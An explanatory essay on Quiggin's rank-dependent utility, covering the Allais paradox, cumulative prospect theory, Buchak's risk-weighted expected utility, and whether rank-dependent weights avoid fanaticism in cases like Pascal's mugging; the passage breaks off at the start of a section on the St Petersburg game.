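# Rank-dependent utility and the fanaticism debate

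## How Quiggin's theory weights outcomes by rank

Rank-dependent utility (RDU) is a theory of choice between options whose outcomes are uncertain but have known probabilities. The economist John Quiggin's *A theory of anticipated utility* (1982) set it out under the name "anticipated utility". Older theories multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability. In RDU the multiplier also depends on how the outcome ranks from best to worst, so a 1% chance of the worst outcome can count for more or less than a 1% chance of a middling one. Economists took up the theory because people's choices did not fit the older ones. It now forms the core of cumulative prospect theory, a leading description of how people choose, and of the philosopher Lara Buchak's account of how they should choose. It also bears on a dispute in ethics over "fanaticism", the idea that a tiny chance of an enormous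 payoff can outweigh any sure good.

### Expected utility and the Allais paradox

Quiggin generalised expected utility theory. In that theory, each outcome has a number, its utility, and an option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. A fair coin toss between outcomes with utilities 4 and 10 has an expected utility of 7.

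Daniel Bernoulli proposed the idea in 1738 to explain why people pay so little to play a certain game. The game pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8, and so on for some number of rounds. Each round adds $1 to the average payment, so a hundred-round game pays $100 on average. Yet Wakker (1989) recounts in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance* that people would usually pay no more than $4 for it. Bernoulli suggested that the utility of money grows as its logarithm. If so, the game is never worth more than $4, however many rounds it has.

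In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern revived expected utility for their theory of games. As Quiggin (2002) summarizes it in *Expected utility*, they attached a utility to every outcome of an uncertain prospect and judged the prospect by the mean of those utilities. Philosophers mostly treat the theory as an account of how people should choose, while classical economics often used it to describe how they do choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* opens with this distinction.

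In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais put forward two choices that cause trouble for the descriptive job, and on some views for the other one too. The first is between $1m for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5m, an 89% chance of $1m and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1m and a 10% chance of $5m, with nothing otherwise. Chew and Epstein (1989), in *A Unifying Approach to Axiomatic Non-expected Utility Theories*, follow the statistician Leonard Savage in spreading the options over 100 equally likely cases, which work like numbered lottery tickets:

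| Option | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| B | $5m | nothing | $1m |
| C | $1m | $1m | nothing |
| D | $5m | nothing | nothing |

Many people pick A over B because a sure million is hard to give up. They also pick D over C, because 10% and 11% feel much the same and $5m is a lot more than $1m. Allais's original payoffs were in francs, and Chew and Epstein cite several replications with other payoffs and probabilities in which choices shifted in the same direction.

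No utility function fits that pair of choices. Let the utility of nothing be 0, which is harmless because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Someone who prefers A to B must have

U($1m) > 0.10 U($5m) + 0.89 U($1m),

and taking 0.89 U($1m) from both sides leaves 0.11 U($1m) > 0.10 U($5m). But someone who prefers D to C must have 0.10 U($5m) > 0.11 U($1m), which is exactly the reverse. It makes no difference how cautious the person is or how little the extra $4m matters to them. The table shows where the conflict comes from. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so under expected utility they cancel out. What remains is one and the same choice twice over. Savage thought it self-evident, once the options stood in this form, that the shared tickets should not matter.

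### Why weighting each probability separately fails

Bernoulli had replaced amounts of money with their utilities. An obvious next step is to transform the probabilities too, by multiplying the utility of each outcome by w(p), where p is that outcome's own probability and w is an increasing weighting function with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. Psychologists had worked with versions of this approach since the 1940s, but it has a serious problem.

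Suppose that w(p) = p² and that utility equals money. An even chance of $100 or $101 then scores 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 101 = 50.25, while a sure $100 scores 100. A person who follows the formula therefore chooses the sure $100 over a gamble that pays at least $100 and might pay $101.

Economists say that one option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a higher chance. The gamble stochastically dominates the sure $100, and hardly anyone would defend a theory that ranks the gamble lower.

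The economist Jagdish Handa published a model of this kind in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1977. The journal received ten comments, each pointing out that the model violated stochastic dominance, according to Wakker's *The History of Prospect Theory for Risk and Its Future for Ambiguity* (2025). It printed only Fishburn's, *On Handa's "New Theory of Cardinal Utility"* (1978). Another came from Quiggin, then a civil servant at the Bureau of Agricultural Economics in Canberra who was writing an honours thesis. Handa's axioms included respect for stochastic dominance, as Quiggin notes in *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty* (2022), so the model broke one of its own assumptions.

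Wakker shows that weighting each outcome's probability separately causes this problem for any nonlinear weighting function w. If w is not linear, there are two probabilities p and q for which w(p + q) differs from w(p) + w(q). If w(p + q) is larger, consider a gamble that pays one sum with probability p and a slightly smaller sum with probability q. Lowering the first sum to equal the second merges them into one outcome with probability p + q. Their combined weight jumps, so the gamble's score rises even though the gamble is worse. If w(p + q) is smaller, raising the lower sum to match the higher one makes the score fall even though the gamble is better.

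Dividing the score by the total of the weights also fails, although it repairs the first example (50.25 divided by 0.5 is 100.5). With w(p) = p² still, an even chance of $100 or nothing scores 50 after the division. Raising the prize to $101 in half of the cases where the gamble would have paid $100 improves the gamble, but the weights become 0.0625 for $101, 0.0625 for $100 and 0.25 for nothing, and the score drops to 33.5.

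Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky knew about the problem when they published prospect theory in 1979, which weights probabilities in a way that Quiggin describes as broadly similar to Handa's. They added an "editing" phase, in which the decision-maker removes dominated options before scoring the rest. This stops people from choosing a dominated option when the better one is also available, but it doesn't change the options' scores.

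When the scores come from the simple formula above, such a patch can make a person's preferences cyclic. A third option, a 90% chance of $102 and otherwise nothing, scores 0.81 × 102 = 82.62. The sure $100 beats this option, and this option beats the even chance of $100 or $101, which scores 50.25. But the even chance beats the sure $100, because editing removes the sure $100.

### Quiggin's repair

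Quiggin arrived at RDU while trying to correct Handa's model. Quiggin's 2022 account reprints an example from the original paper that explains the intuition. A worker's income for the year is equally likely to be any amount, to the cent, from $20,000.01 to $21,000.00, so each amount has a probability of about 1 in 100,000. The worker also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning a job that pays $1m a year. Under Handa's approach, the million must get the same weight as an income of, say, $20,439.72, because the two are equally probable. Quiggin found it reasonable to weight them differently, since a person may well give special attention to the million as the extreme outcome, while $20,439.72 is just one of a hundred thousand similar wages.

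So the weight has to depend on rank. The way to arrange this is to apply w to the chance of doing at least this well, and never to the probability of a single outcome. List the outcomes from the best, x₁, to the worst, xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The decision weight of an outcome, the number that multiplies its utility, is w(chance of this outcome or better) minus w(chance of strictly better). Written out in full:

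RDU = w(p₁) U(x₁) + [w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁)] U(x₂) + … + [1 − w(p₁ + … + pₙ₋₁)] U(xₙ)

The weights always sum to 1, because each weight subtracts the term that the previous one added, leaving only w(1) = 1. If w(p) = p, each decision weight equals the probability of its outcome, and the formula reduces to expected utility.

If w(p) = p², the better outcome in the earlier gamble on $100 or $101 has weight w(0.5) = 0.25, and the worse one has weight 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The gamble therefore scores 0.25 × 101 + 0.75 × 100 = 100.25, slightly above the sure $100, as it should.

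Regrouping the sum shows that this holds in general. The regrouped sum starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which the person is certain to reach. Each step up the ranking then adds the gain in utility multiplied by w of the chance of getting at least that far. For the gamble, this gives 100 + 0.25 × 1. If one option dominates another, its chance of reaching each level is at least as high, and for some level it is higher. Since w is increasing, its total must be higher too. Merging outcomes also no longer causes a jump in value, because when two neighbouring outcomes become equal, their weights w(p) and w(p + q) − w(p) add up to w(p + q).

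Wakker regards this small change in the formula as an essential step in the founding of behavioural economics, and explains it with an analogy. The utility of $10 is the utility of all ten dollars together. The counterpart for probability is the total chance of getting an outcome or anything better. The chance of that exact outcome is only the last part of this total, like the tenth dollar.

Here w always applies to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, while Quiggin's own function, f, applies to the chance of doing that badly or worse. The two conventions describe the same choices, and w(p) = 1 − f(1 − p) converts one into the other. For example, w(p) = p² corresponds to f(p) = 2p − p². In the gamble above, f(0.5) = 0.75, which is the weight that the $100 already had. When w bends upwards, f bends downwards, so a statement about the "curvature of the weighting function"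 can mean opposite things in two papers.

The same w(p) = p² deals with Allais's choices. Let nothing, $1m and $5m have utilities 0, 1 and 2.

- Option A, the sure $1m, scores 1.
- In option B, $5m has weight w(0.10) = 0.01 and $1m has weight w(0.99) − w(0.10) = 0.9801 − 0.01 = 0.9701. The total is 0.02 + 0.9701 = 0.9901, so A wins.
- Option C scores w(0.11) × 1 = 0.0121.
- Option D scores w(0.10) × 2 = 0.02, so D wins.

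Expected utility with the same utilities favours the $5m gamble both times, by 1.09 to 1 and by 0.20 to 0.11. The difference comes from ticket 11. In option B, the 1% chance of nothing has a decision weight of 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199, about double its probability. In the second choice, going from an 11% chance of winning to a 10% chance lowers w by 0.0021, about a fifth of the change in probability. The same percentage point therefore gets nearly ten times as much weight near certainty as it does at low probabilities. With this w, the common pattern appears whenever the utility of $5m is between 1.21 and 2.99 times that of $1m.

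### Two sources of caution

Under expected utility, all caution about risk comes from the utility function. A person prefers receiving the average payment of any gamble for certain to taking the gamble exactly when utility is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. But how much someone values extra money seems separate from how they feel about taking chances, and psychologists objected for decades to using the utility function to capture both. RDU can represent the two separately.

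Two people can both value an even chance of $100 or nothing at $25, but for different reasons. For the first, w(p) = p and utility is the square root of money, so the gamble has a utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as a sure $25. This person is cautious because the second $50 adds less utility than the first. For the second, every dollar adds the same utility, but w(p) = p², so the gamble is worth 0.25 × 100 = $25. This person is cautious because w lies below the line w(p) = p, which shifts weight from good outcomes to bad ones.

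The two kinds of caution lead to different valuations when the stakes are small compared with what the person already has. If both prizes increase by $10,000, the gamble pays $10,000 or $10,100. The person with square-root utility values it at about $10,049.94, only six cents below its average, because the utility curve is almost straight over such a short range. The person with w(p) = p² values it at $10,025, still $25 below the average.

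Quiggin's theory can also explain another old puzzle, because its weighting function need not produce risk aversion everywhere. Many people both insure their homes and buy lottery tickets, although both are bad bets on average and insurance reduces risk while lottery tickets add to it. In 1948, Milton Friedman and Savage tried to explain this combination by putting bends in the utility function, but Wakker reports that their explanation did not hold up empirically. Rank-dependent weights can explain the combination even if utility is linear.

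Suppose a person's utility equals money, w(0.001) = 0.01, and w(0.999) = 0.98. A $1 lottery ticket gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of $500, an average return of 50 cents. The prize is the best outcome, so its weight is w(0.001) = 0.01, and the person values the chance of winning at $5 and buys the ticket. The same person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a $100,000 house to fire. The average loss is $100, and an insurer charges $500 to cover it. The fire is the worst outcome, so its weight is 1 − w(0.999) = 0.02, and the person treats the risk as a $2,000 loss and buys the policy.

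A weighting curve that is steep at both ends and flatter in the middle gives rare extremes of either kind more weight than their probabilities. The function w(p) = p² gives this extra weight only to the bad extremes. A person with that function and linear utility would buy some insurance but would never pay the average return for a lottery ticket.

### The axioms and their correction

Economists usually want a theory of choice to rest on axioms, simple conditions on preferences from which its formula follows, because these show what a person commits to by using the formula. The key axiom behind expected utility is independence, which requires that if you prefer one gamble to another, you still prefer it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with a third gamble. Allais's pair of choices violates this axiom. Quiggin kept a weaker version that applies only to fifty-fifty mixtures of gambles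 whose outcomes are in rank order.

The axiom concerns two gambles with the same list of probabilities, each with its outcomes ordered from worst to best. Each gamble has a certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount exactly as good as the gamble. A third gamble has the same probabilities, and its outcome at each rank is the certainty equivalent of a coin toss between the first two gambles' outcomes at that rank. The axiom requires this third gamble to be exactly as good as a coin toss between the first two gambles' certainty equivalents.

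As a side effect, f(1/2) must equal 1/2, and therefore so must w(1/2). To see why, suppose utility equals money, the first gamble is an even chance of $0 or $100, and the second pays $40 either way.

With w(1/2) = 1/2, the gambles are worth $50 and $40. The coin tosses at the two ranks are worth $20 and $70. An even chance of those is worth $45, the same as a coin toss between $50 and $40. With w(p) = p², the gambles are worth $25 and $40, and the coin tosses at the two ranks are worth $10 and $55. An even chance of those is worth $21.25, but a coin toss between $25 and $40 is worth $28.75, so the axiom fails. This happens because the worse side of each toss gets three-quarters of the weight, and the second gamble's outcome is the better side at one rank and the worse side at the other.

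The 1982 theory therefore excludes w(p) = p², the function used in most of the examples above. Later formulations dropped the restriction. Quiggin now uses "anticipated utility" only for the special case with f(1/2) = 1/2 and calls the general theory "rank-dependent expected utility", a name he took from Chew and Epstein.

The general theory keeps a weaker form of independence. If two options pay the same on some lottery ticket, changing that shared payment should not reverse a preference between them, as long as the change leaves the order of the payments across tickets intact. Allais's choices do not meet this condition, because ticket 11 pays less than tickets 12 to 100 in option B but more in option C. No single ordering of the tickets fits all four options, so a person can pick A and D without breaking the weaker rule.

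Quiggin's derivation of the formula from the axioms was also wrong, even with the restriction on f. The 1982 dominance axiom was too weak to guarantee that f never decreases, or that it never rises above 1. A stretch where f falls produces a negative decision weight, and improving an outcome with a negative weight lowers the score, which is the fault the theory was supposed to fix.

Twelve years later, Quiggin and Wakker (1994) showed in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility* that a minor change to the axioms gives a correct result. They replaced the weak condition with two others. Raising the probability of the better of two outcomes must never make a gamble worse, and improving either outcome of a fifty-fifty gamble must make it better. Quiggin credits Wakker as the main author of the correction.

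Several others found the same formula independently: John Weymark in 1981 while studying social welfare, and Menahem Yaari and Allais later in the decade. David Schmeidler extended rank-dependent weights to choices with unknown probabilities. Wakker (1990) argued in *Under Stochastic Dominance Choquet-Expected Utility and Anticipated Utility Are Identical* that Schmeidler's theory and Quiggin's coincide when the probabilities are known and preferences respect stochastic dominance.

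## Two theories built on rank-dependent weights: cumulative prospect theory and Buchak's risk-weighted utility

Rank-dependent utility requires w to increase but does not otherwise specify its shape. Psychologists measured the shape in the laboratory to describe how people choose, while Buchak, whose theory is about how people should choose, lets each person determine it.

### Cumulative prospect theory

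In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) replaced the separate weights of their 1979 theory with rank-dependent ones. They credited Quiggin with this approach for known probabilities and Schmeidler for unknown ones. Their new theory, cumulative prospect theory (CPT), satisfies stochastic dominance without any editing and handles options with any number of outcomes.

Unlike Quiggin's theory, CPT assumes that people care about gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now, rather than about their total wealth. With the median estimates from Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, a gain of x dollars has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x dollars has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88. The exponent of 0.88 makes each further dollar won or lost matter slightly less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, making a $100 loss hurt more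 than twice as much as a $100 gain pleases.

CPT also ranks gains and losses separately, each with its own weighting function. It applies w⁺ to the chance of gaining at least a given amount, as in RDU, and w⁻ to the chance of losing at least a given amount, so the ranking of losses starts from the worst. Suppose you roll a die, win the number shown in dollars if it is even, and pay that number if it is odd. The chance of winning at least $4 is 1/3 and the chance of winning more is 1/6, so the $4 prize has a decision weight of w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6). Likewise, the $3 loss has a weight of w⁻(1/3) − w⁻(1/6). When a gamble mixes gains and losses, the weights need not sum to 1. With the curves that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, the six weights in this game sum to about 0.87.

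Their subjects were 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford with no special training in decision theory, each paid $25 for three one-hour sessions. A computer displayed a gamble, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, next to seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, finer list then narrowed the range. The midpoint between the lowest sure amount accepted and the highest one refused gave the gamble's certainty equivalent. The students went through 28 gambles over gains and 28 over losses, and the medians for four of them show the pattern:

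| Gamble | Average result | Median certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 |

The students sought risk when a gain was unlikely and avoided it when a gain was likely. With losses they did the opposite. Tversky and Kahneman call this the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed all four parts.

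They fitted the weights with a formula that has a single parameter:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ = 1, then w(p) = p. The median estimates were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and both give a curve shaped like a backwards S, steep near 0 and near 1 and flatter in between. A 1% chance of the best gain gets a weight of about 0.055, more than five times its probability, while a 99% chance gets only 0.91. So small chances of an extreme outcome get more weight than their probability, and near-certain outcomes get less. Tversky and Kahneman found that the formula fits well for probabilities from 5% to 95%. They warned that nearer the ends, people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it completely. Their experiment used no probability below 1%.

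The data also favoured CPT over plain RDU. RDU uses one weighting curve for both gains and losses, which forces w⁻(p) to equal 1 − w⁺(1 − p). If w⁺(0.5) is below one half, w⁻(0.5) must be above it, but both were below one half for all 25 students. The reference point mattered too. Starting from an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50, the students needed an extra $62 on the prize to accept a loss $30 larger. When the experimenters added $70 to the payoffs, so that no outcome was a loss, an extra $29 on the higher payoff made up for $30 less on the lower one.

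### Experiments that vary rank alone

Most estimates of w come from gambles with two outcomes, which reveal little about whether rank matters. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, used gambles with three outcomes. These paid $24 with probability 0.3, and otherwise either $18 or a third amount, X. They raised the $24 to $29 and measured how much the $18 had to fall before subjects were indifferent to the change. That reduction reveals the weight on the $24 relative to the weight on the $18.

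X is the same before and after the change, so under expected utility its size makes no difference. In CPT it matters whether X is above or below $24, because the $24 is the middle outcome if X is $30 but the best if X is $21. When X has a probability of 0.4, lowering X from $30 to $21 should therefore switch the weight on the $24 from w(0.7) − w(0.4) to w(0.3), although no probability has changed.

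Under standard estimates of w, raising X past $24 should have shrunk the reduction by 22% to 46%, but the observed changes were between −3% and +3%. When X had a probability of 0.4, for example, subjects gave up $4.34 on average with X above $24 and $4.32 with X below it.

A straight-line w would also produce this result, since rank makes no difference to expected utility. Bernheim and Sprenger ruled out that explanation by changing the probabilities while keeping the ranks fixed. The answers then implied a clearly curved w, about 19% less steep between 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9. The older approach of weighting each probability separately fitted these answers better than CPT did, but it failed another test. It implies that splitting one outcome into two nearly equal ones can make a gamble more attractive, whereas subjects valued the gamble less after the split. Bernheim and Sprenger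 suggest that people dislike gambles with more outcomes because they are harder to understand.

Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger’s Experiment*, replied that the experiment had measured shortcuts rather than preferences. Each subject faced 980 questions, most of them about nearly identical gambles, and the main thing at stake was a 30% chance of a few extra dollars. Subjects might well ignore X because it appears on both sides. Weber and Kirsner (1997) had asked for prices instead of direct comparisons, which makes this shortcut harder to use, and they did find rank dependence.

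Abdellaoui and colleagues also showed that separate weights can greatly overvalue a gamble. In one example, a gamble has a 1% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying each of 99 amounts between $1 and $1.001. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, separate weighting gives the gamble a value of $6.90, more than six times the most it can pay.

Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, then ran seven new versions of the experiment with about 700 subjects. They trained subjects to understand the probabilities, cut the task to nine decisions in six of the versions, and multiplied the payoffs by 4 or 16 in some versions. On average, changes in rank changed the weights by 3% or less. A few differences in individual versions reached 15% or more, but all except one were in the opposite direction to what CPT predicts.

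Cancelling X can't fully explain this. In some of the new tasks, X differed by $1 between the two gambles, and subjects responded to the extra dollar, yet rank still made almost no difference. Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, still argued that the stakes were too small. He cited a 2007 experiment he ran with Diecidue and Zeelenberg, which used payoff differences of at least €20 and mostly supported rank dependence, although some weights changed even when ranks did not. Wakker's bibliography lists 59 violations of prospect theory, but he still considers CPT the best descriptive theory available overall.

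The descriptive case for rank dependence therefore rests heavily on the fact that it stops a theory with nonlinear probability weights from recommending dominated options. But when experimenters vary only rank, the predicted effect is often absent.

### Preference or error

Even if CPT describes choices well, its curve might reflect mistakes rather than attitudes to risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this with 673 people, who put dollar values on sets of 100 boxes. One set had $25 in 90 boxes and nothing in the other 10. In the lottery version, subjects received the contents of one random box. In the "mirror" version, they received the average of all 100 boxes, $22.50, for certain.

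The mirror involves no risk, so valuing it at anything other than $22.50 is an error. But the fourfold pattern appeared in the mirrors too, at roughly the same strength as in the lotteries, and subjects who showed it more strongly in one task tended to do so in the other. Oprea concludes that much apparent probability weighting comes from the difficulty of adding up the value of a complicated prospect, and that policymakers should not treat it as a preference.

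Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the results to a confusing design. Three-quarters of the subjects made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median subject priced mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. According to the research blog Data Colada, 21% of Oprea's subjects, compared with about 3% in earlier studies, gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25.

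Careless answers can produce what looks like the fourfold pattern. A 10% chance of $25 is worth $2.50 on average. Someone who answers at random on a scale from $0 to $25 will usually overvalue it, because most of the scale lies above $2.50. The same person will usually undervalue a 90% chance of $25, which is worth $22.50 on average, because most of the scale lies below that.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the pattern in mirrors remains among the error-free subjects when measured by the mean instead of the median. Both findings can be correct if most careful subjects price mirrors properly and a minority makes large errors in one direction. A later experiment by George Wu, which Data Colada also describes, avoided the scale by offering simple choices between two options. People took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely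 ones when choosing lotteries, but showed no such difference with mirrors. Only half of them took the 10% lottery, though, so the support for prospect theory was partial.

Some of the measured curve is therefore probably error, but Oprea's data cannot establish how much. Someone who overweights a 1% chance because the calculation is hard would presumably want to correct the mistake. Overweighting that persists once the person fully understands the gamble is more plausibly a preference, but it could still be an unreasonable one. Tversky and Kahneman offered CPT only as a descriptive theory, so defending curved weights as rational requires a different kind of argument.

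### Buchak's theory of rational choice

Lara Buchak made that case in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), uses the RDU formula, in which w represents the person's attitude to risk. It has no reference point and uses a single w for all outcomes.

*Buchak on risk and rationality*, an overview on the philosophy blog M-Phi, gives the example of a person who prefers £50 for sure to a fair coin toss for £100 or nothing. Buchak considers this preference reasonable even if the person values every pound equally.

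Buchak's argument starts from how people choose means to their ends. Utilities capture how much a person wants each outcome, and probabilities capture how likely each option is to bring it about. Neither settles how much a chance of doing better should count against a chance of doing worse. One person may care most about securing a decent minimum, while another is willing to risk that minimum for a chance of something excellent. Buchak thinks both can be choosing sensible means to their ends. In *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Easwaran (2026) summarizes her argument as the claim that improving any possible outcome must make an option better, but that the improvement need not count in proportion to its probability.

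Suppose a fair coin toss pays 10 utils (units of utility) or nothing. A person with w(p) = p² values the toss at w(0.5) × 10 = 2.5 utils, half its expected utility, and so would rather have 3 utils for sure. Diminishing returns cannot explain this low value, because utils already measure how much the person wants each outcome.

The same argument limits which weighting functions are acceptable. If w were flat between 0.3 and 0.5, an outcome whose place in the ranking fell within that range would have a decision weight of zero. Improving the outcome would then not raise the option's score, even though it gives the person a real chance of something better. Buchak therefore requires w to be strictly increasing, as well as continuous.

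This seems to rule out maximin, the most cautious rule, which ranks options by their worst possible outcomes. Maximin corresponds to a w that equals 0 for every probability below 1 and 1 at probability 1. It is indifferent between two gambles with the same worst outcome even if one dominates the other.

Easwaran recovers the caution without this fault by letting the weights become infinite. The function −log(1 − p) is strictly increasing, starts at 0, and goes to infinity as p approaches 1. The worst outcome of any gamble then has infinite weight, so a gamble with a better worst outcome always ranks higher. When two gambles have the same worst outcome, we can set its utility to 0 and rank them by their other outcomes, which have finite weights.

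One gamble gives an even chance of 2 utils or nothing, and a second gives equal chances of 2 utils, x utils and nothing. The first scores 2 × log 2 = 1.386. In the second, the 2 utils have a weight of log 1.5 = 0.405 and the x utils have a weight of log 2 = 0.693. The gambles are equally good when x is about 0.83, whereas expected utility would require x to be 1. Someone with these weights therefore accepts a lower middle prize in return for a smaller chance of nothing. Any increase in x still makes the second gamble better.

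The generalization drops two of Buchak's axioms, which exist to keep any outcome from having infinite weight. If both the best and worst outcomes get infinite weight, the rule also cannot compare two gambles when one has the better best outcome and the other has the better worst outcome.

### Choices over time

The main objection to REU is that it can recommend a plan in advance and then, after the person learns something new, recommend against carrying it out. This can happen because REU violates Savage's sure-thing principle, the rule that tickets paying the same under two options should not affect the choice between them.

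The Allais lottery shows how, again with w(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1m and $5m. Tickets 12 to 100 pay $1m. If one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, the holder learns only that, and must then choose between $1m and a gamble that pays $5m on tickets 1 to 10 and nothing on ticket 11.

Before the draw, planning to take the $1m scores 1 and planning to gamble scores 0.9901, so taking the money is the better plan. But once the holder learns the ticket is among the first eleven, the gamble offers a 10 in 11 chance of $5m and scores (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65. The sure $1m still scores 1, so the holder now wants to gamble. An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would want to gamble both before and after learning this.

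Someone who foresees this change of mind knows that keeping the choice open is worth only 0.9901, so they would pay a small fee to have the choice removed and receive $1m on every ticket. This leaves them worse off on every ticket than if they had kept the choice and taken the $1m. They would also refuse free information, choosing now rather than waiting to learn whether their ticket was among the first eleven.

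R. A. Briggs pressed this objection in 2015, arguing that people who violate the sure-thing principle can end up with strategies that do worse than an available alternative in every possible case. Buchak accepts that the theory has drawbacks but denies that they make such people irrational. The holder can avoid the fee by being resolute, which means sticking to the original plan and taking the $1m, but must then act against a preference that is rational at that moment according to REU.

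The other way is to be sophisticated, which means predicting one's later choices and picking the best option given those predictions. A sophisticated person pays the fee, and a defender can say that the better plan was never available to someone who was going to abandon it. Buchak argued in 2010 that refusing information can be reasonable because evidence can mislead. In the lottery, for example, someone who holds ticket 11 and learns only that it is among the first eleven will gamble and lose $1m they would otherwise have kept.

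The defence of sophisticated choice is stronger, but it makes what a person can achieve depend on their own predictable changes of mind. Expected utility maximizers with stable utilities never have to pay to control such changes. In this example the fee is small, lowering utility by at most 0.0099 on a scale where $1m is worth 1.

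## Whether rank-dependent weights avoid fanaticism

With w(p) = p², a 50% chance of a prize is worth half its expected utility, and a 1% chance is worth a hundredth of it. The discount grows as the prize becomes less likely. Such weights look useful in ethics because, under expected utility, a tiny chance of something enormous can outweigh any ordinary good.

Fanaticism is the thesis that for any sure good and any probability above zero, some large enough payoff at that probability is better. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call it recklessness in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. The parallel thesis for bad outcomes is that any certain harm is preferable to a tiny chance of a large enough disaster.

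Quiggin developed his theory to explain choices like Allais's. Later philosophers, writing about Buchak's version, asked whether it avoids fanaticism. Quiggin's own example of the worker with a tiny chance of a $1m job suggests that the theory doesn't, since it explains why an extreme outcome might get extra weight.

### Pascal's mugging

The standard test case comes from *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), a dialogue named after a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky. An unarmed mugger tries to persuade Pascal to hand over his wallet. Pascal maximizes expected utility, and his utility has no upper limit because every happy day of life adds 1 util, however many he already has. The wallet contains 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him.

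The mugger claims to have magical powers. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) chance that the mugger has them and will use them to keep any promise. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days in return for his wallet. The promise has an expected utility of 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 utils, and giving up the wallet loses Pascal 1 util, so he hands it over.

Suppose Pascal uses RDU. Handing over the wallet loses him 1 util for certain and gives him a chance p of gaining N utils. The option scores −1 + w(p) × N, so he pays whenever w(p) × N is more than 1. With w(p) = p², the promised 10¹⁸ days get a weight of 10⁻³² and add only 10⁻¹⁴ to the score, so Pascal keeps his wallet. But if the mugger promises 10³⁴ days at the same probability, they add 100 and Pascal pays.

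Beckstead and Thomas show that this holds for every version of the theory with unbounded utility and a strictly increasing w. Let the utility of nothing be 0, and take any sure good x and any probability p above zero. A gamble that gives y with probability p and nothing otherwise has value w(p)u(y). Because w(0) = 0 and w is strictly increasing, w(p) is above zero. If utility is unbounded, some payoff y has utility greater than u(x)/w(p), so w(p)u(y) is greater than u(x) and the theory ranks the gamble above the sure good. The shape of w affects only how large y has to be.

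Some shapes of the weighting function make Pascal easier to mug. The curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to gains gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ a weight of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, more than a million times the probability itself. Even with their loss aversion and slightly diminishing value of gains, a promise of about 3 × 10¹¹ days would persuade him, while the expected utility maximizer in the dialogue needs more than 10¹⁶. These figures extrapolate the curve far beyond their data.

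A weighting function that makes Pascal more cautious about the mugger's promises also makes him more vulnerable to threats. Suppose the mugger threatens a catastrophe, and Pascal again gives the threat a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. The catastrophe is the worst outcome of refusing, so with w(p) = p² its weight is 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², almost exactly double its probability. Pascal therefore pays once the threatened loss is just over 5 × 10¹⁵ utils, about half the loss required under expected utility. Any other w that lies below the line w(p) = p also gives unlikely gains less weight than their probability and unlikely disasters more.

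Rank-dependent weights do help if larger promises are less believable. Early in the dialogue, Pascal gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying ten times the wallet's contents, but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times as much. Suppose the probability of receiving N days is 1/N^0.75. The expected utility of the promise is then N^0.25, which grows without limit. With w(p) = p², the promise adds 1/N^0.5, which shrinks. In general, the value of ever larger promises shrinks toward zero under expected utility only if their probability falls faster than 1/N, while under w(p) = p² the probability only has to fall faster than 1/√N. Bostrom's mugger gets around this by asking how likely he is to keep any promise, however extravagant.

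### The St Petersburg game

Bernoulli's coin game raises the same problem when the number of rounds is unlimited. This version, the St Petersburg game, pays 2ⁿ utils with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite.

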